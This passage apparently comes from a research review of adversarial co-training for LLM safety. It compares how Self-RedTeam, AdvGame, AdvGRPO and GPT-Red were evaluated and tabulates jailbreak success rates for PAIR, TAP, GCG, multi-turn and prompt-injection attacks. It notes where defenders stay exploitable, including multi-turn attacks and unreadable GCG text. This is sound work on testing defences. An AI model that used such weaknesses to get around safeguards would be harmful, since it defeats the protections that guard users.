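|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | After 200 steps | Fixed benchmarks and three adaptive attack programs |
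| MAGIC | After a set number of rounds | Single-turn and multi-turn benchmarks |
| AdvGame | After 48 hours or 1,000 steps | Fixed benchmarks, three adaptive attack programs and its own trained attacker |
| AdvGRPO | When rewards levelled off | Fixed benchmarks |
| GPT-Red with GPT-5.6 | At about the scale of a production training run | Held-out attacks, human attacks and new attempts by GPT-Red |

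For Self-RedTeam's Qwen 7B model, the success rates of two adaptive attack programs fell, from 30.5 to 18.5 per cent for PAIR and from 55.5 to 33.6 per cent for AutoDAN. A third program, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 80 per cent of the time, down from 88. Training used only single prompts, so the game did not include attacks of this third kind. It did include the kind used by PAIR and AutoDAN, and their results show that the attacker could still find many successful prompts even though the defender appeared almost perfectly safe in training.

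Paulus and colleagues ran a similar test on three versions of the Qwen 7B model, giving their own attacker ten tries at each request. The attack methods PAIR and TAP search for readable prompts, while GCG uses the model's weights to search for text that need not be readable.

| Attack success, % | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
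| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

Neither of the two searches that produce readable attacks beat AdvGame's own attacker against the AdvGame defender. This is better evidence of a local balance than a flat curve is, because two outside methods failed to find a more successful attack of the kind the game allows. GCG did much better, but AdvGame's penalty keeps its attacker close to ordinary language, so the defender had little training against text like GCG's and remains easy to exploit outside that restricted game.

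GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts on GPT-5.6 in an indirect prompt-injection test. It could query the model and revise each attack, but it had trained only against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. A stricter test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train the attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The tests on Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO did not meet this standard either.

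Results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that such a test could matter. Before co-training began, they trained a 14B attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1. Training raised the attacker's success rate on HarmBench requests from 33 to 79.5 per cent with a single prompt, and from 60 to 91 per cent over several turns. An untrained attacker would therefore have missed more than half of the single-prompt weaknesses that the trained one found. GPT-4.1 had not been through their co-training, so a co-trained defender might resist these attacks better.
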